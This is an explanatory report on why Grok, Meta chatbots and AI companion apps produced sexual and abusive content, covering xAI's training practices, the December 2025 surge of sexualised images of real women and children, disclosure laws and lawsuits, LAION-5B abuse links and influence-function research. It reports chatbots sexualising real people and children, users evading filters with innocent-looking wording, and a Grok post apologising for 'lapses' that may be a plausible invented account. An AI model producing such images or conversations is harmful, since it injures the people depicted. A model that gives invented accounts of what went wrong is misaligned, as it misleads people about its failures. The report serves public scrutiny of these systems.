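*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites three people who said xAI originally advised teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, to avoid teaching Grok how to make it. Two people said this rule had changed by summer 2025. One, who worked on the image generator, reported being told that it was fine to label AI-generated nude images. Another, who worked on audio, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager described a stream of recordings of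 users' sexual conversations with Grok, some from Tesla cars. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

Documents support some of this account. The reporters obtained a copy of a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual and violent content, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. From the source code of Grok's website, the reporters also obtained and verified the instructions for Ani, a companion that looks like an anime character. xAI instructed Ani to be jealous, to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be ready to write in the style of Literotica, a site where people publish erotic stories.

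That last instruction works only if the model has already learned what stories on Literotica are like, most likely during pretraining. The corpus need not have included the site itself, since other erotica and discussions of the site might have been enough. Many chatbots must have learned similar things from web text. xAI differed in instructing its model to use what it had learned, and reportedly in training it to do so well.

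xAI gave Ani sexual instructions and, according to former employees, trained Grok on sexual conversations at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Either could have been enough on its own. These accounts also don't show whether the training made Grok less likely to refuse other harmful requests. Training on role-play as a villain has had that effect on smaller models, but xAI has published no comparison of Grok before and after the training.

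The change in labelling rules may not explain everything. From spring 2025, the person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If compliance was already that high in the spring, it was high before at least part of the change. But one employee's recollection isn't enough to establish the order of events.

Heavy sexual use could also feed back into the training data. In June 2026, two former xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images, videos, role-play or other adult content, according to The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*, which summarizes a report in the technology publication The Information. Nobody has published data to check this, and "traffic" could mean messages, users or computing time, which would give very different figures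 if videos make up much of the sexual use. High demand doesn't show that Grok learned from pornography, because people looking for sexual content will go to the chatbot that provides it, whatever it was trained on. But if xAI trains on their conversations, as the former employees claim, its decision to allow sexual content also shapes the post-training data for the next version.

### The images of real people

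In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's X account to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Three organisations analysed samples of these images.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how the New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, another non-profit, looked at how people were dressed. Its figures appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the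 report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law.

| Analysis | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | Over half |

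The most widely quoted figure, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, is CCDH's. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the calculation. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and 101 as likely to show sexualised children. It multiplied these shares by the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted:

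12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

With a random sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1% either way. The figure for children is much less certain. Chance gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any errors in judging who is a child.

The definition of a sexual image matters more here than the sampling. CCDH counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition includes clothed people and doesn't require the person to be real or the image to be nonconsensual, so 3 million is not a count of nude pictures or of victims. The New York Times's lower estimate of 1.8 million covers only women and is deliberately conservative. Both estimates imply abuse on an enormous scale, because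 so many of the requests concerned photographs of real people.

How much the training data matters also depends on which of these definitions is used. An image model can learn to put someone in a bikini without training on pornography, because swimwear is common in ordinary photographs. Removing every pornographic picture from Grok's training data would probably have prevented few of the bikini images, though it might have reduced the explicit ones, as filtering did in *No Safe Dose*. xAI hasn't published enough about its image model's training data for anyone to estimate the effect.

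The social-media content that mattered most here was the photograph, which users supplied as input and which may never have been in any training set. Someone who had kept every picture of herself out of training data would still have had no protection from this.

Easier access and Musk's publicity also explain the timing of the surge in Grok's image posts far better than anything the model had learned from its training data. According to the Canadian investigation, xAI gave Grok's X account the ability to edit pictures in about April 2025 and introduced a model that preserved people's faces better in July. On 23 and 24 December, it added a button for editing any image on X, which took users to Grok's website. Musk posted an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as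 in the nine days before. The investigation's timeline lists no new image model between July and the surge.

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately used innocent-looking wording to get round their safeguards. Some users certainly did, but if half or more of the images were sexualised, the safeguards were either very weak or did not cover most of what people asked for. Siddiqui and colleagues report, citing two people, that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One source told them that X's usual check for known abuse images would not automatically flag a newly edited picture.

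Journalists also quoted a post from Grok on X stating that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). If the model generated that post, it is very weak evidence of what went wrong, because a chatbot has no access to its developer's internal findings unless someone provides them, and it can produce a plausible apology on request.

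### What the limits changed

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who pay for certain features. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

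AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January, a drop of at least four-fifths in about two weeks. By then, X had announced only the limit on non-paying users. Paying users may have made different requests, or xAI may have added filters without announcing them or even fine-tuned the model, but the pretraining corpus can't have changed in that time.

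Tests after the mid-January announcement found large gaps in the new block. Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing deepfakes fairly easily from a free account just after the announcement, though X may have tightened its filters later. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the block as applying only where such images are illegal, and found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app after the announcement. When a model refuses a request in one country and accepts it in another, the difference comes from a product rule.

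In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Leaving old images up shows poor moderation, which is a different failure from generating new ones. The same month, the Canadian commissioner concluded that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards but had not demonstrated that they worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and maintained that they were taking all reasonable steps.

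All the published estimates cover only images Grok posted publicly. According to figures from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, Grok generated 10 billion images a month in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make about 3 billion in nine days, so the 4.4 million on X would be roughly 0.15% of the total. The proportion of sexual images among the rest could be higher or lower. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made with its standalone app and website.

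### Meta's written rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

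Such a rule can explain why a chatbot would flirt with a child without the need for a theory about pretraining data. Almost any language model can write romantic conversations, because novels and films are full of them. A company therefore has to train its model not to have them with children. If raters follow a document that calls such conversations acceptable, they won't mark them down, and post-training will teach the model that they are allowed.

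The document shows what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots did it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as minors. Meta dismissed those findings as the result of artificial testing. Neither report compared versions of the chatbot trained under different rules. But a written rule permitting the behaviour is more direct evidence that Meta's rules influenced it than anyone has that Facebook or Instagram posts did.

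### Four companion services

In October 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four providers of AI companions to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* is unusually useful because it reports their answers about training data, users' messages and chatbots' replies separately. The table shows what each provider reported about pornography, which eSafety defines to include sexually explicit chat.

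| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked its own models' pretraining data | Yes | Yes | Did no pretraining | Had no models of its own |
| Fine-tuned on users' conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checked users' messages | On all models | On some models | On half of its models | No |
| Checked or steered replies | Yes | On the models it hosted | Not on its main model | No |
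| Let users choose adult content | No | Yes, with a switch | Through a companion's settings | Yes, with a switch |

Chai reported using classifiers to detect pornography in the training data for all its relevant models, but its service still let users turn adult content on or off. Either the screening left enough pornography in the data for the models to learn to write it, or the ability came from later training and other companies' models.

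The clearest comparison of rules with data comes from Character.AI, which ran a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters, fewer characters and more training to keep the model within its rules. The company told eSafety that all but one of its other proprietary models used the same training data as the model for teenagers. Any difference between what a teenager and an adult could get from those models would therefore come from post-training and filters. eSafety did not test how well the filters worked, and no provider had robust age checks, so a child could reach the adult version by giving a false age.

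Chub AI relied on its choice of models far more than the others did. It used models that other people had fine-tuned and shared publicly, picked ones it believed were less likely to generate adult content, and did not check their replies. It fine-tuned more than half of these models itself, but checked the fine-tuning data for new child abuse material for only 11% of those. A service like this depends almost entirely on training that somebody else did, often with undocumented data. Where that data came from could matter a great deal, because no later check would catch a bad model. Chub AI blocked access from Australia on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety issued the notice.

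The other three providers used customers' conversations to improve their models. Character.AI reported checking this data for pornography, and Chai reported removing harmful content from it. Nomi described a classifier for this stage that looked for child abuse material and self-harm but not for pornography. Explicit chats between adults could therefore become training examples for its companions, much as former employees describe at xAI. A company that permits sexual conversation and trains on its customers' chats will end up with sexual training data even if it started with none.

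eSafety's figures for complaints are a poor measure of how sexual each service was. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography that broke its rules, Chai 504, and Nomi received none. Chub AI's terms of service didn't mention pornography, so by definition nothing could break them. Character.AI was also the most popular of the four with Australian children. A strict rule and a large audience both produce more confirmed reports.

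eSafety does give a good reason to filter training data as well. It warns that a model trained on adult pornography and innocent pictures of children may be able to combine them into abuse material. Rules and filters can block such output, but they sometimes fail, and a model that lacks the ability would be safer when they do. The providers' answers are also unverified, because eSafety did not test their systems, and companies under investigation have an interest in describing their safeguards generously.

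### Why other chatbots refuse more

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train on large amounts of web text, which almost certainly contains some pornography and abuse even after filtering. But they have largely stayed out of the pornography market, which xAI has entered. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on editing images of people. They also report that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to people familiar with the company, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. xAI has since tried to recruit more.

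The models most likely differ because these companies train theirs to refuse and check the results, since they don't want to sell this kind of product. Post-training alone can do this, as the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 showed, and it can also make a model less strict. If the former employees are right, xAI first told its staff to avoid sexual examples and later told them to use such examples.

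Chatbots trained on broadly similar web text can therefore have very different limits, so pornography or abuse in a corpus is not enough to make a chatbot produce it for anyone who asks. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the source of the data matters. The companies' corpora overlap but aren't identical, and xAI has access to X's archive on terms its rivals don't have. Training on short posts may have weakened Grok's refusals, as it did for some small models in the Twitter experiment, or it may have made no difference once xAI had finished post-training.

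Refusals can also hide what a model learned. Two chatbots may both decline a racist request even though one would continue a racist thread far more readily if its safeguards failed. Common Sense Media found a similar problem with Grok's companion for teenagers, which in long conversations eventually began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit content. Most safety tests use short exchanges, which would have missed this.

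Researchers could look for the effect of X posts in base models, which have had no post-training. xAI released the base model of Grok-1, the first version of Grok, in March 2024, and anyone with enough computing power could compare how it continues neutral and hostile openings with how other base models of a similar size and age do. A difference would not prove that X posts were the cause, because the models' training data differ in many other ways. The result also might not apply to the versions behind the scandals of 2025 and 2026, which are much newer than Grok-1. To isolate the effect, xAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with X posts and one without.

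## What developers disclose, and what lawsuits and laws are bringing out

Outsiders could explain the differences between chatbots much better if developers disclosed what data they used for training. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tracks how much large developers reveal. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was one of the subjects companies revealed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

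xAI scored zero on all twenty of the index's data indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. One indicator required a breakdown of the data by kind of source, such as the percentage from social media. Others covered how the data was cleaned and whether anyone outside the company could inspect it. The raters found relevant text for only two of the twenty, both about users' data. That text, a passage in xAI's privacy policy, lets the company use people's prompts and Grok's replies to improve its service, but the raters judged it too vague to count. A zero means that xAI had not published the answer, so it doesn't show that xAI filtered its data less than its rivals did.

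Public information about other chatbots' training data is mostly limited to broad categories. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and machine-written data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Business announcements can be more specific. Reddit announced agreements in 2024 that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and Meta has told European users that it trains on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. None of these announcements gives the share of social-media posts in a finished training corpus.

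### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, and companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, is the company's completed form. The table compares the two sets of rules with xAI's answers.

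| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template | xAI's answer for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets, crawlers and main websites crawled | Examples such as "social media posts", and types of website |
| Amount | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | One of three size bands for each medium | Over 10 trillion tokens and over 1 billion images |
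| Permission | Whether the developer bought or licensed data, and whether copyright covers it | Licences, other private datasets and respect for opt-outs | Licences for some text and images; no training on posts by X users who opted out |
| Users' data | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from the model's users or its other services | Yes to both |
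| Machine-written data | Whether the developer used any | Which models produced it | Grok and internal models |
| Screening | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose | Measures against illegal content | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |
| Share of social-media or adult text | Not required | Not required | Not given |

Neither set of rules has a field for lawful pornography. The EU's question about screening covers only illegal content, so a developer can answer it fully without mentioning whether it kept or removed adult sites. This omission reflects the form's purpose, which is to help people exercise their rights, not to explain why a chatbot writes erotica. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as the example of people the summaries should help.

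Developers must list the websites from which they crawled the most data, according to lawyers at Pinsent Masons. For large companies, the template requires the top tenth of domains by volume. xAI named no domains and described only types of site, including academic repositories, document-sharing platforms and "community sites". Readers can't tell from this whether the community sites include Reddit or 4chan.

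xAI's summary does establish that social-media text is in Grok's training data. Its remark about opt-outs also strongly implies that X supplied some of it. But when the form asked which of xAI's other services had supplied user data, the company described only conversations with Grok. The size band doesn't help much either. One per cent of 10 trillion tokens would be 100 billion, already more than all the Reddit text in Dolma, and the true share could be far lower or higher. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the summary with those of other companies and found that the bands often put very different models together.

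xAI has said little more about filtering. Its model card for Grok 4, from August 2025, mentions removing duplicates and classifying data for quality and safety. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*, the company adds that public datasets go through "safety filtering". Like Reflection in its report on Beam, xAI doesn't define the term or say how much it removed.

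The opt-out also leaves some doubt about whether Europeans' posts may be used to train Grok. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court over its use of those posts. The regulator's announcement of the resulting agreement covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, although Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* described the agreement as a permanent end to the practice. In April 2025, the regulator opened a new inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. xAI's 2026 summary mentions only people who opted out, not a general exclusion for Europeans.

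### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to reveal them without compensation would be an unconstitutional taking of property. It also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. On the last point, xAI asked whether a developer could simply name "the Internet" as a source or had to list items such as the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The answer matters a great deal for adult material, because a developer that may write "the Internet" never has to mention a pornographic site.

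On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought consumers could plausibly use them to choose between models, for instance by checking whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI also complained that the law tries to influence its models' viewpoints through their data, but the judge found nothing in the text to support this.

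His decision was only a limited win for the law. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning its First Amendment claim, and he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. xAI's problem was that it had argued in generalities and hadn't shown what was special about its own data, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court.

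xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants the judges to apply a stricter test, under which California would need a compelling interest and a closely tailored rule. Popular AI summarises the other arguments. xAI contends that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, that these help people judge where a system's biases might come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

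The EU summary weakens xAI's position somewhat, since the company has now published its source categories and a size range without obvious harm. It has also posted a California disclosure that names broad groups of data. But AB 2013 requires details missing from the EU summary, including when the developer first used each dataset, so xAI can still argue that full compliance would do it more harm.

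*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the three-judge panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, pressed California's lawyer on the limits of the state's power to demand information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Until it does, the duty to disclose remains in force and the case in the lower court is on hold. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a defeat for xAI would leave its constitutional claims undecided. A broad win for xAI could affect more than training data. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that xAI's reasoning would call many other AI transparency rules into question.

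### The claim that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images

In a complaint filed in a California federal court on 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI included images of such abuse in the training data for Grok's image and video tools, and that Grok then generated new abuse material showing her and other victims. Images of the crimes against the plaintiff, who is suing as Jane Doe, have circulated online for about two decades. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first public lawsuit to accuse xAI of training on such material. Earlier suits concerned what users made Grok do with ordinary photographs.

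She also alleges a feedback loop, in which an illegal image that Grok generates and someone posts could help train the next version. According to the complaint, xAI's terms treat public X posts and Grok's output as training data by default. In its EU summary, xAI reports training Grok 4.5 on users' interactions and on images and video generated by its own models, which confirms part of her claim. The summary doesn't show that any abuse material got through xAI's screening. It also doesn't describe the image generator's training data, because Grok 4.5 is a model that generates text.

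There is stronger published evidence about what Grok produced than about what it was trained on. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos* reports that, according to the suit, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified the AI-generated material showing the plaintiff. Tothemaonline's *Θύμα παιδικής κακοποίησης μηνύει την εταιρεία του Μασκ*, a Greek article based on reporting by the Guardian, says that, according to her lawyers, digital fingerprints of images helped to find it on X. One of the lawyers, Margaret Mabie, says that a link to a known series of images proves that the child is a real, identifiable person. Prosecutors can't prove this in most cases about generated images.

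Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't prove that the images were in the training data. A user could have uploaded one of the old pictures and asked Grok to alter it, and the complaint describes Grok as a tool designed to turn real photographs into sexual content. But image models sometimes memorise pictures they were trained on. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to reproduce about 100 of its training pictures almost exactly, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. A model might also memorise pictures that people have copied for twenty years, if filters didn't remove them from its training data.

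xAI could use its internal records to distinguish between these explanations. Its logs would show whether the user supplied a picture, and it could compare its training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. A match would prove that the training data contained such material, but the comparison would miss any abuse images that haven't already been identified.

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not immediately respond to NDTV's source about the complaint, and the allegation was still untested as of early September. In other proceedings, xAI has blamed users. In July it brought its first such suit, against a South Carolina man accused of using Grok to make abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In late August, it sued two men facing criminal charges and asked that they cover the costs of lawsuits victims had brought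 against it. The company also says it made more than 73,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. This is evidence that xAI detects a good deal of illegal use, but it doesn't show what was in the training data.

### What inspection found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a training dataset, is confirmed to have included links to child sexual abuse material. A German non-profit published the dataset in 2022, and it lists about 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to such material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

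Thiel could not legally collect and look at the pictures, so he used LAION's scores for unsafe content to pick out likely links. Software then compared the images with fingerprints of known material, and he sent suspected cases to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for checking. He couldn't check images that had disappeared from the web, so his count of 3,226 is probably an underestimate.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024, it released a new version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Around the same time, Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Copies that people had already downloaded still worked, and deleting links from a dataset doesn't change a model that has trained on the images.

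The suspected entries made up only about one in 1.8 million. Thiel's investigation proved that abuse images were present in the data, but not what effect they had. In his judgement, they probably had some influence on the model's output, but the model could also produce abuse imagery without them. He was more worried about repeated copies of the same picture, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

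Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 by pointing out that the public knows about these images only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. But a summary like xAI's would not have revealed the images. Thiel needed the links themselves, and AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish anything that detailed.

Lawyers are now trying to link a training dataset to particular harm. A group of plaintiffs who first sued xAI over sexual images made from photographs of them have added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), they allege that the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on a dataset containing explicit material and released without adequate safeguards. Inadequate safeguards could matter even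 if the explicit training data made no difference.

### Adult films on Meta's network

In July 2025, the adult-film companies Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media sued Meta in California for copyright infringement. They alleged that Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to copy at least 2,396 of their films since 2018 in order to train its AI models. Their evidence came from software that records which internet addresses share a file. Some of the addresses belonged to Meta, and the companies attributed others to a hidden network that they said Meta controlled.

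Meta called the claims bogus and asked the court in October 2025 to dismiss the case. It argued that the downloads traced to its own addresses came to only about 22 a year, which looked more like employees or visitors watching pornography than a company assembling a dataset. It also said that the downloads began years before its relevant research on video models, and that its rules forbid generating adult content.

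The number of downloads is a good argument against systematic collection, as long as the hidden network wasn't Meta's. The rule against adult output is a poor argument, because a company can train on material that it won't let its models produce. The plaintiffs' evidence is also incomplete, because address records can show that a file reached a network but not what happened to it next. The film companies themselves also suggested that Meta shared their popular films to get faster downloads of other files, since BitTorrent favours users who upload. If so, Meta might have copied thousands of adult films without training on any of them. Even proof that Meta trained on video would reveal little about what its chatbots learned from text.

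### Tracing a behaviour to documents

With full records, a court could settle whether a document was in a corpus, whether the developer had permission to use it and what screening it had gone through. It would still not know whether the document affected the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers can estimate that with influence functions, which calculate how a model's output would change if one training document counted for slightly more, without training the model again:

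influence of document *x* on output *f* = −∇*f* × *H*<sup>−1</sup> × ∇*L*(*x*).

Here ∇*L*(*x*) and ∇*f* measure how the model's prediction error on the document and the log-probability of the output change as each parameter changes. *H* measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves, so the document has less effect on a parameter if changing that parameter would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. For a model with one parameter and invented values of −2 for ∇*L*, 3 for ∇*f* and 4 for *H*, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. The result is positive, so giving the document more weight would make the output more likely. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

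*IF-GUIDE* found that the standard way of scoring training documents by their influence on a model worked badly for toxicity. Researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, scored every document for its influence on toxic text, deleted the highest-scoring documents and trained again. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had scored highly because of their common words and punctuation, which influence almost anything a model writes.

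The improved method subtracts each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. It then selects up to 2% of all tokens, favouring those in documents with many high scores, and penalises the model during training for predicting these tokens. The table shows the results for a model with a billion parameters, which wrote 25 continuations for each opening. The first classifier mainly detects open abuse, and the second detects subtler prejudice.

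| Method | Openings with at least one toxic continuation, first classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Removing documents a classifier rated toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| DPO after training | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| Steering word choice with a reward model | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% |

IF-Guide did best on both measures, although its advantage over steering was smaller on the second. The second measure is the fairer test because the researchers had also used the first classifier to choose the toxic examples that guided IF-Guide. The model became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 18.7 to 22.2.

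This is an impressive way to make a model less toxic, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that the selected tokens caused the toxicity. The researchers did more than remove those tokens. They trained the model to avoid them, which could reduce toxicity even if the tokens had contributed little to it. The experiment that did test removal used the standard method, and its results were disappointing.

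A large developer would probably have enough computing power to try this. Using a small stand-in model, the researchers could score a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take 75,000 chip-hours, and xAI had 200,000 chips in one cluster by May 2025. The researchers tested no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether such a small stand-in would give useful scores for a model the size of Grok.

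To calculate an influence score, outsiders need both the model's parameters and its training documents. xAI has released the parameters of Grok-1, so anyone could estimate how a particular tweet would affect that model, but they couldn't tell whether the tweet was in its training data. For newer closed models, outsiders have neither. A score for the base model would also leave out the effects of post-training.

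The lawsuits may not fill this gap even if the plaintiffs win access to the data. Copying a film can infringe copyright, and possessing an abuse image is a crime, whether or not the material changes how a chatbot behaves. Neither side would need to prove such a change, so a court could establish exactly what a developer trained on without anyone testing its effect.
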